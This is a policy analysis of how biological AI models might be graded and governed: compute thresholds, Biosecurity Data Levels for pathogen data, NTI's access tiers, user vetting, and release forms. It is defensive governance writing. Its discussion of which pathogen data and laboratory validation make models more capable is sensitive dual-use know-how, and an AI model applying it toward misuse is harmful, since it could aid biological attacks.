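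The team set out to develop a structured and repeatable approach. One way to test repeatability is to have two panels rate the same tools without conferring, then count how often they agree. Some agreement would be luck. Two panels that handed out colours at random, in the same proportions as the index, would agree on about 38% of tools:

0.51² + 0.26² + 0.23² ≈ 0.38.

If the panels agreed on 70%, they would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52. The type of disagreement would also matter. A tool that one panel rates red and the other amber will probably get some attention either way, but a tool that one panel rates green may get none.

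The ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had come out in the 18 months before the research, and developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to Chan and colleagues. If that pace continues, most tools on a new list made in spring 2027 would be newer than the 2025 report. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to keep ratings current.

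A tool that hasn't changed may still need a new rating if someone connects it to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason. Zakaria warns that such a connection could make misuse easier, and a green rating for the tool alone would not cover the combination.

### Leaving the tools unnamed

The index does not name its 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues think this is a deliberate precaution against misuse, and a sensible one because most of the 13 red tools are free to download in full.

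The drawback is that outsiders can't check the ratings. They can't look up a red tool's published results and argue that it belongs in amber, or point to a more capable tool that the team left out. Users can't tell whether their software is on the list. A developer could correct a factual error only if the assessors contacted them privately.

The missing names are hard to work around. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out which laws and policies apply to the protein engineering tools in the index, so they had to build a substitute list. They started with 361 protein engineering models from Epoch AI's data and assigned 103 of them to countries by hand, using the affiliation of each paper's corresponding author. This gave them 42 American models and 11 British ones. They acknowledge that the list is only a proxy for the finalists, and they can't know how many names the two lists share.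 Their account of the index also says four categories remain after protein engineering when there are seven, a slip that a public list would make less likely.

They took the same precaution by discussing categories of tools instead of individual tools. They published their code but withheld the data files that link tools to risks.

Assessors have options between full secrecy and a public list. They could publish the 57 pairs of scores without names, which would let anyone recalculate the colours under a different rule. They would probably have to leave out each tool's category and country, because those details could identify a tool among only 57 finalists. They could also show the names to a second group of experts under a confidentiality agreement and publish how far that group agreed. Neither step would satisfy a developer who wanted to contest a rating in public, but together they would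 answer most questions about whether the method works.

### Priorities and duties

Carter and Butchello propose grades that determine who may use a tool, whereas the colours in the index are meant only to help decide which tools experts should examine next. Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools more closely, repeating the assessment periodically, investing in safeguards and oversight, and coordinating between countries.

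Other writers have described the red group in stronger terms. Zakaria labels it "recommended action", and RAND says red indicates high concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same 23% as having high misuse potential, and Chan and colleagues refer to tools "classified as potentially dangerous". None of these descriptions is unreasonable, but a reader who sees only the last might assume that someone had tested the tools and found them dangerous.

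The two uses need different cut-offs. A team that sets priorities can work down from the highest score until it runs out of time or money, so its cut-off can change from year to year. A developer with legal duties needs a fixed cut-off and advance notice of it. Mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly listing a harmless tool for follow-up wastes a few weeks of an expert's time, while wrongly restricting it could delay research for everyone who uses it.

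Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) among the improvements for future assessments. The current colours therefore probably give little weight to a tool's benefits. A tool that predicts immune escape could be red and also be one of the most useful to vaccine makers. A regulator who restricted every red tool would be doing so without considering whether each restriction did more good than harm.

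A green rating is also unsuitable for use as a release permit. Carter and Butchello would allow full open release only for tools with a very low level of misuse-relevant capability. Green means "no immediate action", a weaker finding that could apply to a fairly capable tool that is immature or hard to obtain. If its developer relied on the rating and published the weights, the tool would become easier to obtain and might no longer qualify as green.

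## Training compute and training data as tier boundaries

The Global Risk Index could rate only tools that already existed, and by the time experts rate a tool, its developers may have published the weights. Before training starts, developers already know roughly how much compute they will use and what data the model will learn from, and they can still change either one. A regulator can check both from records, without running a dangerous test. A tier based on compute or data is a forecast of what the finished model can do, and data gives a better forecast than compute.

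### The threshold of 10²³ operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

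The lower figure meant more oversight for biological models than for general-purpose ones, according to *Breaking down the Biden AI EO*, a guide from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Both figures were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

### Estimating a model's compute

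For a model that reads sequences much as a language model reads text, a common estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

*N* is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, whose final values are the weights. *D* is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is the unit in which a model reads its data, such as one letter of DNA for the genome model Evo 2. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

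Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens for the largest version, so

*C* ≈ 6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴.

That is more than 22 times the threshold, although the team released Evo 2 in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked. A smaller version has 6.5 billion parameters and processed 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.4 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. But its developers call it the 7B model, and putting 7 billion into the formula gives 1.01 × 10²³, just over the threshold, so a legal cut-off would need precise counting rules.

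*D* must also count repeated passes through the training data. Brixi and colleagues list the largest version of ESM3, a protein model, with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP for those figures, but they report 1.07 × 10²⁴. Training on the same data more than twice could explain the difference.

The formula works poorly for some biological models. A structure predictor may compare every pair of positions in a protein and refine its answer several times, so it does far more arithmetic per parameter than the formula assumes. Fine-tuned models make up about a fifth of Epoch AI's database. Fine-tuning may take very little compute, so a rule would have to state whether the compute used to train the original model also counts.

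### Why small models can matter more

While the order was in force, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* looked at nearly a hundred models and found that one clearly exceeded the threshold, by a factor of six. Over a dozen more were within a factor of ten of it.

A model does not need much training compute to be good at one narrow task. A general protein model has to learn patterns from all kinds of life, while a specialised one may need only examples of a single property. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised protein models. *ViroBench* (Dong, 2026) tested DNA and RNA models on viral tasks and found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. One small model improved by 67.5% over its original version after training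 on more varied data.

A small model trained on the right pathogen data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on plant genomes, but no compute threshold would place the smaller model in the higher tier. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the small model would also cover many harmless models of the same size.

The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left another gap. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens of training data. That dataset could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences then known and still be mostly text. Such a model would have been below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one.

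A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, though perhaps more slowly than people expected. Epoch AI first estimated that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. Villalobos and Atanasov later examined over 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, after which growth slowed notably. A regulator who had raised the threshold in line with the first estimate would probably have raised it too far.

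Training compute is still an easy way to identify large general models, whose abilities are hard to predict from their purpose. High compute is a reasonable reason to assess a model, but compute is a poor basis for exempting models from assessment.

### Five levels of data

The proposal in *Science* to restrict a narrow band of sensitive pathogen data grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering. The companion preprint by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out the proposal's five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

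| Level | What a model could learn | Typical data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | The vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Sequences with notes on function, laboratory measurements of those traits | Users with accredited identities |
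| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Sequences with notes on function, laboratory and animal studies of those traits | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Similar data on variants with enhanced traits | Screening in advance |

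A plain genome sequence from a human virus would be BDL-1. Adding measurements of how particular changes affect the virus's spread could move the dataset to BDL-3, or to BDL-4 if it covered variants shown to be worse than natural ones. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data this high because cells and organisms are so complicated that it is difficult to work out what a virus does from its genome alone.

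The technical safeguards are also cumulative. At BDL-1, the data provider would keep logs, limit how much anyone can download, record users' stated purposes and watch for unusual behaviour. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaked data.

At BDL-3 and above, researchers would run their code in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that keeps the data inside and releases results only after a check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records, but not for large AI training runs.

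Some of the proposed tools are not ready. For example, hidden marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also include hardware that keeps data masked during analysis in their BDL-3 safeguards, but warn that durable masking may be very difficult or impossible.

### New data and a new board

The controls would apply only to newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall sensitive data once it is on the open web. Restricting data that is already public would therefore burden honest users and do little to stop malicious ones.

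Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the broad levels into specific rules that name the viral families, the traits measured and the quantity of data. The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting them, preferably with a simple tool from the board. A trained institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

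These arrangements respond to problems with older US policies on dual-use research, which have asked non-experts to apply vague standards and in many cases bind only institutions with government grants. The data rules would also cover private companies. Bloomfield and colleagues think NIH, as the world's largest funder of basic research, is too close to scientists to be the long-term regulator, but they would accept NIH rules as a start if Congress moves slowly.

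### Models trained without viral data

Using training data to set a tier makes sense only if a model needs pathogen data to become good at pathogen tasks. The ESM3 comparison supports this assumption, since leaving out viral proteins worsened predictions about viruses.

Evo 2 provides further evidence. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses and laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, but it was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were "effectively random".

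These tests do not show how much of the weakness comes from the missing data, because there was no version trained on that data for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained one model design at five sizes, with and without viral proteins, keeping the amount of training the same. They then compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results from ProteinGym, using 31 datasets for viral proteins and 186 for other proteins.

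Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's average rank correlation on the viral sets by 0.124, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That model had 3 billion parameters. The fall was 0.068 at 650 million parameters, and there was no statistically clear fall at the three smaller sizes. Results on other proteins hardly changed at any size. The largest model took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, less than 6% of the old reporting threshold, so the choice of data made a measurable difference even in a model too small to have required reporting under the order.

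The fall is an average, and its size varied considerably between viral families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the only family in which it was statistically clear, and results for some other families barely changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that viral data helps in general, but weak evidence about any particular pathogen. It also measured predictions about mutations, which are several steps away from designing a working virus.

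Bloomfield et al. and Maiwald et al. both report that further training restored some of the excluded capability, so a grade based on the original training data may not stay accurate.

### From a data level to a model's tier

The simplest rule would give a model the highest level found anywhere in its training data, including the data used to train any model it builds on. This is similar to the cautious rule for models that belong to several categories.

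A developer could work out a model's tier before training and see what extra duties adding one sensitive dataset would bring. The preprint already links data to release in a similar way. It recommends that when a model is trained on high-hazard data inside a trusted research environment, the operator should keep the raw weights there.

The controls cover only new data, so they might never have applied to a model trained entirely on old public files. A regulator who wanted to use the levels for models would have to classify the old data too, while leaving it free to download.

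The rule will rank some models too high. Unless the board set minimum quantities, a single restricted sequence among billions would put a model in the same tier as one trained almost entirely on restricted sequences. A very small model may also learn little from dangerous data. At the three smaller model sizes that Maiwald and colleagues tried, training on viral proteins made no clear difference to predictions about mutations. Exempting small models on that basis would be risky, however, because the small model in *ViroBench* gained so much from better data.

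Other models would rank too low. As Maiwald and colleagues increased the size of their models, those trained without viral proteins improved about 36% as much on viral mutations as the unrestricted models did (plausible range 13% to 60%). Some of what a model learns from other proteins evidently carries over to viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the levels will need revision if large models can do without functional data.

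BDL-1 to BDL-4 also cover only viral data, so data about bacteria or toxins is BDL-0 by default. A model that designed more harmful toxins could therefore be in the lowest tier, however capable it was. Jaime Yassif of NTI considers it an open question whether data controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range, but she supports tiered access either way.

Finally, the regulator has to know what data a model was trained on. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that private or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. If a developer will not disclose the data, the regulator could reasonably place the model in a high tier by default until tests show that a lower one is safe.

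Those problems are manageable if the data level sets only a default tier, which an assessor can change after testing the model. The data level would then mainly determine which models to test first.

### Costs to research

The people most affected would be virologists and vaccine researchers. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* says that biosafety concerns, along with technical problems, have already constrained the use of AI in virology. Researchers also have reason to worry about access, because the committees that control NIH's human genetic data can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

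Bloomfield and colleagues cite those complaints and propose deadlines and appeals in response. They also want Congress to fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories could comply, with user fees covering part of its running costs. They argue that controls could even benefit open science, because developers would have less reason to withhold their models if the data needed to restore a dangerous ability were hard to get. This is plausible for data that does not exist yet, but less so where suitable data is already public.

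The preprint would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because delay could lead to more deaths. Somebody would have to make that decision within days, when detailed data on the pathogen might also be most useful to an attacker. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* calls this a genuine tension.

Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, argue that governing these models mainly by their potential for misuse is reactive, and want policymakers to invest in the benefits as well. American policy is moving in that direction. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asks Congress for a single point of access to high-quality biological data and for standards that make the data ready for AI.

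But restricting access to biological data can also improve access for approved researchers. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly expect their levels to encourage common formats, which would make the data more useful to those researchers.

### Data that is already public

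Controls on new data will not affect the viral sequences that are already public or the models already trained on them. Public databases hold billions of protein sequences. Viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in one of the main databases, according to Epoch AI, but that is still several million sequences. A table in *ViroGym* (2026) lists at least eight established families of protein models that kept viral sequences in their training data.

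One answer is that the most worrying data is scarce and expensive to produce, so much of what a future model would need does not exist yet. This has some independent support. The National Academies expect biological AI to keep depending on large datasets because scientists do not know the underlying rules well enough to do without them. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the Academies' chapter, adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

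BDL-1 covers sequences and structures. Restricting new ones would achieve little, because so many similar files are free to download, and it would affect more researchers than restrictions at any other level. The case for restriction is much stronger at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where each new dataset could give attackers something they cannot already get. If a government wanted to try the system on a small scale, it would make sense to start with those two levels.

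### Other countries

A laboratory abroad could produce the same measurements and post them online for everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect negotiations to be difficult but argue that no country benefits when dangerous capabilities spread. They cite the Human Genome Project, in which countries agreed on how to share data.

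According to the notes for the podcast episode *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), most high-tier data comes from the United States, so American rules could cover much of it before any treaty existed. That advantage might not last, because strict American rules could push some of the work abroad. A single unrestricted copy of a dataset would also undo the controls on it.

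## Four risk levels matched to checks on users

In their January 2026 framework for NTI, Carter and Butchello ask developers to consider several things, including training data. The framework has four risk levels, which determine what people must show before they can get the full model (its code, training data and weights). They don't have to show anything at level 1, but at level 4 they must show a documented project. Above level 1, people who use the model only through an API face the checks for the level below.

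### How a developer assigns a level

Developers who can't get an expert assessment start from the misuse scenarios for their model's category. They then consider three factors that can raise the risk level: new laboratory data, designs unlike anything in nature, and generality. Among new laboratory data, Carter and Butchello worry most about pathogen data that a developer generates on a large scale, or in repeated rounds that each improve the model.

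Carter and Butchello do not attach numbers to these factors or specify how many of them should move a model up a level, so two careful developers could classify the same model differently. The clearest guidance comes from four examples.

| Level | Example | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone |
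| 2, low | Learned from large amounts of varied protein or genome data and works across many domains of life, but has no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that can evade existing immunity, and probably would not work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants function | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it |

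Carter and Butchello expect fewer models at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

### How much laboratory validation counts

Of the level 2 and level 3 examples, the gene therapy model is narrower but ranks higher, probably because it has a specific worrying ability. Generality is therefore not decisive. It seems to make an existing concern worse but not to create one by itself.

Validation also seems to matter. Carter and Butchello describe the level 2 example as unvalidated and the level 4 example as validated, which suggests that laboratory evidence would move the general model to a higher level. They don't say whether anyone has validated the level 3 model. Because no two examples differ in only one feature, a developer can't tell from them how much validation counts by itself.

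Validation deserves weight because most AI-generated designs fail, so an attacker with an unvalidated model would still have to find the ones that work. A developer who validates a model has already done some of that searching. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, reports that protein designers at a January 2025 workshop emphasized how much laboratory screening it takes to identify a successful design.

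An untested model may still be capable. If a model stays at level 2 because it hasn't been validated, a developer who wants few restrictions has a reason to skip the tests. Another team might also run the tests after release. Evo 2 roughly fits the level 2 description, except that researchers have since used it to help design working bacteriophages. Level 2 may still be right for Evo 2, but the classification is no longer clear.

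Rivera also expects design tools to become more reliable soon, which would reduce the screening an attacker has to do. An assessor would therefore do better to treat missing validation as a gap in the evidence and estimate what tests would probably find.

The examples leave a similar gap between levels 3 and 4. Suppose a developer uses only public data to build a model that predicts how mutations affect a dangerous human virus. The subject matter points to level 4, but the level 4 example includes new laboratory data, which this model lacks. Users might need a documented project or just a credible reason, depending on whether the developer thinks the subject matter or the data matters more.

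The line between levels 1 and 2 would affect the most people, because only level 1 allows full open release. Much other research starts from general protein and genome models, which academic developers often publish in full. Under a strict reading of level 2, biologists would have to register before downloading many models they can now get anonymously.

### What users have to show

At level 2, an automated system confirms the user's email address or phone number. The developer also checks that the user belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. Users can show this with, for example, an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group.

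At Level 3, the developer should be more certain of the user's identity, using a phone or video call or a government identity document to confirm it. The developer should also look for a link to the scientific community, such as publications, conference participation or a job at a company whose mission fits the request. Users should complete a training module on preventing misuse if one is available.

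At level 4, the developer verifies the project itself. The evidence might be a grant document or proof that an institution supports or oversees the work. The developer could also contact a colleague who knows the user's plans.

These checks would achieve little if an approved user could pass the files to anyone. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that a level 2 licence allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and that level 3 and 4 licences forbid sharing. A licence can't physically stop anyone from copying a file. For the riskier models, they also suggest requiring a signature instead of a click, or letting users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads.

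The checks resemble the customer screening done by companies that make DNA to order. According to Carter and Butchello, good practice for these companies includes checking a customer's affiliation even when the sequence is harmless, which is similar to level 2. When an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies check the customer's identity and purpose more thoroughly, as at levels 3 and 4. They often also request documents showing that the customer's institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These requests go beyond the checks in the NTI framework.

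Carter and Butchello justify having no checks at level 1 by noting that a biological AI tool does not supply physical material. The same reasoning may explain why the checks at level 4 are more lenient than those of the DNA companies. Carter and Butchello add that tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

Unlike a DNA company, which sees each order before deciding whether to fill it and can refuse the next one, a developer who hands over a full model decides once, without knowing what the user will later design. This would be a reason for stricter checks than DNA companies use, except that most designs have to go through a DNA supplier before anyone can make them. The framework's lighter checks therefore depend partly on those suppliers screening well.

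The checks will also stop some attackers more easily than others. A level 2 check blocks anonymous downloads, but a malicious student with a university email address would pass it. The same student would find level 4 harder to pass, because it would require a real project and perhaps a colleague to confirm it. In a report on layered defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources. Well-funded groups can work around such barriers, so RAND also recommends systems that detect suspicious patterns of activity.

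### The evidence behind the framework

Carter and Butchello began with six case studies, based on interviews with developers and funders who had set up or considered managed access. They then interviewed 15 more people, who commented on an early version of the framework. In September 2025 they circulated a full draft and discussed it at an online workshop.

The six cases included two US national laboratories, a small foundation that shares datasets, and an international collaboration on vaccines. None was an ordinary university research group, although such groups build many of these tools. The interviews are useful evidence about what managed access involves in practice, but they give much less support for where the four levels are set. Carter and Butchello report no trial in which several people graded the same models, and many of the organisations had assessed their own risks ad hoc, with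 little guidance.

One of the national laboratories has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and runs it only for federal agencies, which receive the results in briefings. Such strict access has made it hard for the group to publish its findings, because few journals will accept results from a model that other scientists can't examine. The foundation, at the other extreme, gave people access after an email request. It had not felt a need for formal checks, since it mostly worked with people it already knew.

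Developers need money and staff to run these checks. The national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and people to vet users, while smaller organisations pointed to cloud computing bills and legal fees. Many interviewees thought level 2 registration would burden users only slightly. Developers could still find it hard to maintain at an institution with few resources or high staff turnover, and levels 3 and 4 need continuing support for more complex decisions.

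Carter and Butchello mainly propose shared platforms that host many models and handle the checks, with funders offering free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Companies may also provide some of this hosting. An interviewee in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) sees a growing number of firms offering biological design through websites or APIs.

Users also need to trust whoever runs a shared platform. Researchers in other countries might be reluctant to use one run by the US government. One interviewee said some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, because they fear their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

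The usual signs of legitimacy also favour people at established institutions. Several interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decision. The framework is flexible at levels 2 and 3, where it accepts a reasonable explanation from users who lack the standard credentials. That would help a scientist at a new institute in a poorer country, but an explanation is much easier to fake than a publication record. At level 4 the suggested evidence is a grant, institutional support or a colleague at the institution, and an independent researcher may have none of these.

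### Are the threats clear enough?

Four months before the NTI framework came out, Rivera argued that managed access was not yet the right control for biological design tools. Rivera's reason was that, without well-defined models of the threats developers are supposed to prevent, it is unclear which tools merit managed access, who should run it and who should be given access. Developers of language models, by contrast, have a more settled list of dangerous capabilities to test for.

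Rivera also thinks the costs would be too high for most academic groups, which would have to pay for servers and then build and maintain an API, probably without extra funding. Academic developers may not be good judges of which strangers to trust. Restrictions can also hinder science. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code, a group of researchers objected in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not been given the code. They warned that other scientists might waste time recreating the model, as some had already done with AlphaFold 2.

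Rivera interviewed Carter for the critique and is a participant in NTI's project. The NTI framework addresses several of the practical complaints. The least risky models would stay fully open, funders would be asked to help with hosting, and peer review and further development would count as legitimate reasons for full access whenever possible.

It addresses threat models less completely. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios and give an example for each level, which gives developers more guidance than Rivera's account does. But a full threat model also requires knowledge of attackers. Carter and Butchello want expert assessors to provide that knowledge, and their simpler method is for developers who lack it.

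Rivera would have US agencies define the dangerous capabilities first, working with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy's national laboratories would expand their computing facilities so that academics could host high-risk models there under tiered access if necessary. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Waiting is risky because, as Rivera acknowledges, nobody can effectively control a model after open release, and more dangerous tools may arrive soon.

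The threat from a model like the level 4 example already seems clear enough to justify checks. Rivera's objection is much stronger at level 2, where registration would affect many users and it is hard to say what an attacker would gain from a general model that nobody has validated.

More precise levels would help, and NTI has promised them. When it released the framework, it said it would work with others on "clear, tiered risk frameworks" and explore building a platform to demonstrate managed access. Yassif repeated the commitment a month later, calling the next step "a clearly defined set of risk tiers". In September 2026, NTI was still calling the January paper a "proposed framework", and a search in early October found no newer tiers. Pairs of examples that differ in one feature, such as the same model before and after laboratory validation, would also help.

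### CEPI's planned platform

CEPI, the vaccine funder, is planning a system that would avoid some of the problems Rivera describes. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to speed up vaccine development, from detecting a new pathogen to preparing the paperwork for regulators, by connecting data and AI tools. CEPI would grade the platform's data and tools by their potential for misuse, and users would face stricter verification for the riskier ones. Carter, who advises CEPI on biosecurity, co-wrote its account of the plan.

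An academic group that contributed a tool to the platform would not need to build its own access system. CEPI would also already know many of the platform's users, because anyone who needs the full range of data and tools will have legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. The platform's access system would also protect patient data, commercial secrets and data covered by international agreements, so some of the cost of checking users would arise even without biosecurity concerns.

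CEPI still has to decide whom to trust. At a March 2026 workshop it held in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's Africa office, participants wanted those decisions to take local context into account and wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee them. This matters most in an outbreak, when researchers who have never used the platform may need it urgently.

CEPI is working with RAND to identify how someone might misuse the platform, which is close to the threat modelling that Rivera wants. But technical development has just begun, so the platform can't yet show whether tiered checks work.

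### Know Your Scientist

In their February 2026 proposal, *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman and colleagues would leave most of the vetting to research institutions. They describe three tiers, but these are layers of safeguards that all apply to the same user, not grades of model:

- **Tier I:** the user's institution confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the proposed use.
- **Tier II:** the model's host screens outputs for resemblance to known pathogens or for hazardous functions.
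- **Tier III:** the host watches for patterns over time that don't fit the user's stated research.

A model subject to Tier III is therefore no more dangerous than one subject to Tier I, whereas an NTI level 3 model is more worrying than a level 1 model.

The second and third tiers produce warnings for a person to review. For example, a researcher developing influenza vaccines might generate sequences similar to viral proteins. The system would flag them, and a reviewer would let the work continue because it matches the researcher's stated purpose. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes generated the same sequences, the reviewer would look more closely. Banks monitor their customers' transactions in a similar way.

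The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts and refuse people and organisations on government sanctions lists. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share the names of users and institutions they had excluded, so that someone who lost access to one tool could not simply move to another.

This arrangement partly addresses Rivera's point that developers are poor judges of strangers, since a university knows its own staff much better than a developer does. It also gives the university a reason to be careful. Researchers without an institution would need one to sponsor them and take responsibility for their work. Finding a sponsor may be harder than giving the reasonable explanation that NTI would accept, because a sponsor puts its own access at risk.

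Once a user has downloaded the weights, the host can no longer apply the second and third tiers.

Feldman and colleagues want the criteria for trusting an institution to become stricter as the model's risk increases. A small protein language model might be available to many institutions, while a model that designs whole genomes might be available only to those with proven oversight. Their framework does not include a way to grade the models' risk, so a host would still need something like NTI's four levels to decide how strict to be.

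## Whether the form of release should change the tier

A host can monitor how people use a model through an API, but not what they do with downloaded weights. The danger a model poses can therefore depend on how its developer releases it. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the harm a model could contribute to if it were fully available to everyone, from residual risk, which is what remains after access limits and monitoring.

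If *I* is the inherent risk and *s* is the share of it that safeguards prevent, the residual risk is

*R* = (1 − *s*) × *I*.

When a model's weights are published, safeguards prevent almost none of the harm, so the risk with safeguards is almost the same as the risk without them. If a well-run API prevented 90% of the harm, a tenth would remain. Designers of a tiering scheme have to decide which of the two risks the tiers should measure.

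### Three designs

One option is a model-only design, which grades the model by its inherent risk, regardless of the developer's release plans, and treats limits on release as a duty. *From Turing to Tomorrow* outlines requirements of this kind for the riskiest biological design tools. These requirements could include allowing unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise.

Another option is a combined score that includes availability. The Global Risk Index works this way, and RAND's planned calculator for developers will include questions about deployment choices as well as the model's characteristics. Chan and colleagues also count accessibility in their tiers, though they grade capabilities instead of whole models.

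In NTI's framework, Carter and Butchello keep a model's risk level the same however its developer releases it, but vary the checks on users.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
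| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

In one variable-duty design, someone who wants the files of a level *t* model has to pass the level *t* checks, while an API user has to pass the checks for one level lower, with level 1 as the minimum. For a level 3 model, for instance, an API user would face only the level 2 checks of contact details and affiliation.

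### One model under each design

A hypothetical model predicts which variants of a livestock virus will escape existing vaccines. An assessor gives it 3 out of 5 for capability and places it at level 3 on NTI's scale. In this example, the combined score is capability plus availability, which is 5 for open weights, 3 for weights that only approved users may download, and 2 for an API. Amber starts at 6 and red at 8. The example also assumes that the middle tier of the model-only design forbids open weights and requires the same checks on all users.

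| Form of release | Model-only | Combined score | Variable-duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Middle tier, not allowed | 3 + 5 = 8, red | Level 3, not allowed |
| Weights for approved users | Middle tier, full checks | 3 + 3 = 6, amber | Level 3, full checks |
| API | Middle tier, full checks | 3 + 2 = 5, green | Level 3, lighter checks |

Under the model-only design, developers have little reason to choose hosting, the safer form of release, because the checks are the same and hosting costs more than sending out files. They can reach a lower tier only by making the model less capable of harm, perhaps by leaving out some training data, or by persuading the assessor that it is already less capable. This gives them a reason to think about danger before training.

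With a combined score, the developer can move the model from red to green by restricting access, without changing the model itself. This gives the developer a strong incentive to restrict access, but it causes a problem if duties depend on the colour. Suppose a red rating requires the developer to withhold the weights. Once the developer withholds them and offers an API instead, the model becomes green and the duty disappears. If the developer then publishes the weights, the model becomes red again, but the weights are already public. A regulator could avoid this by making the green rating conditional on API access and requiring a new assessment before any wider release.

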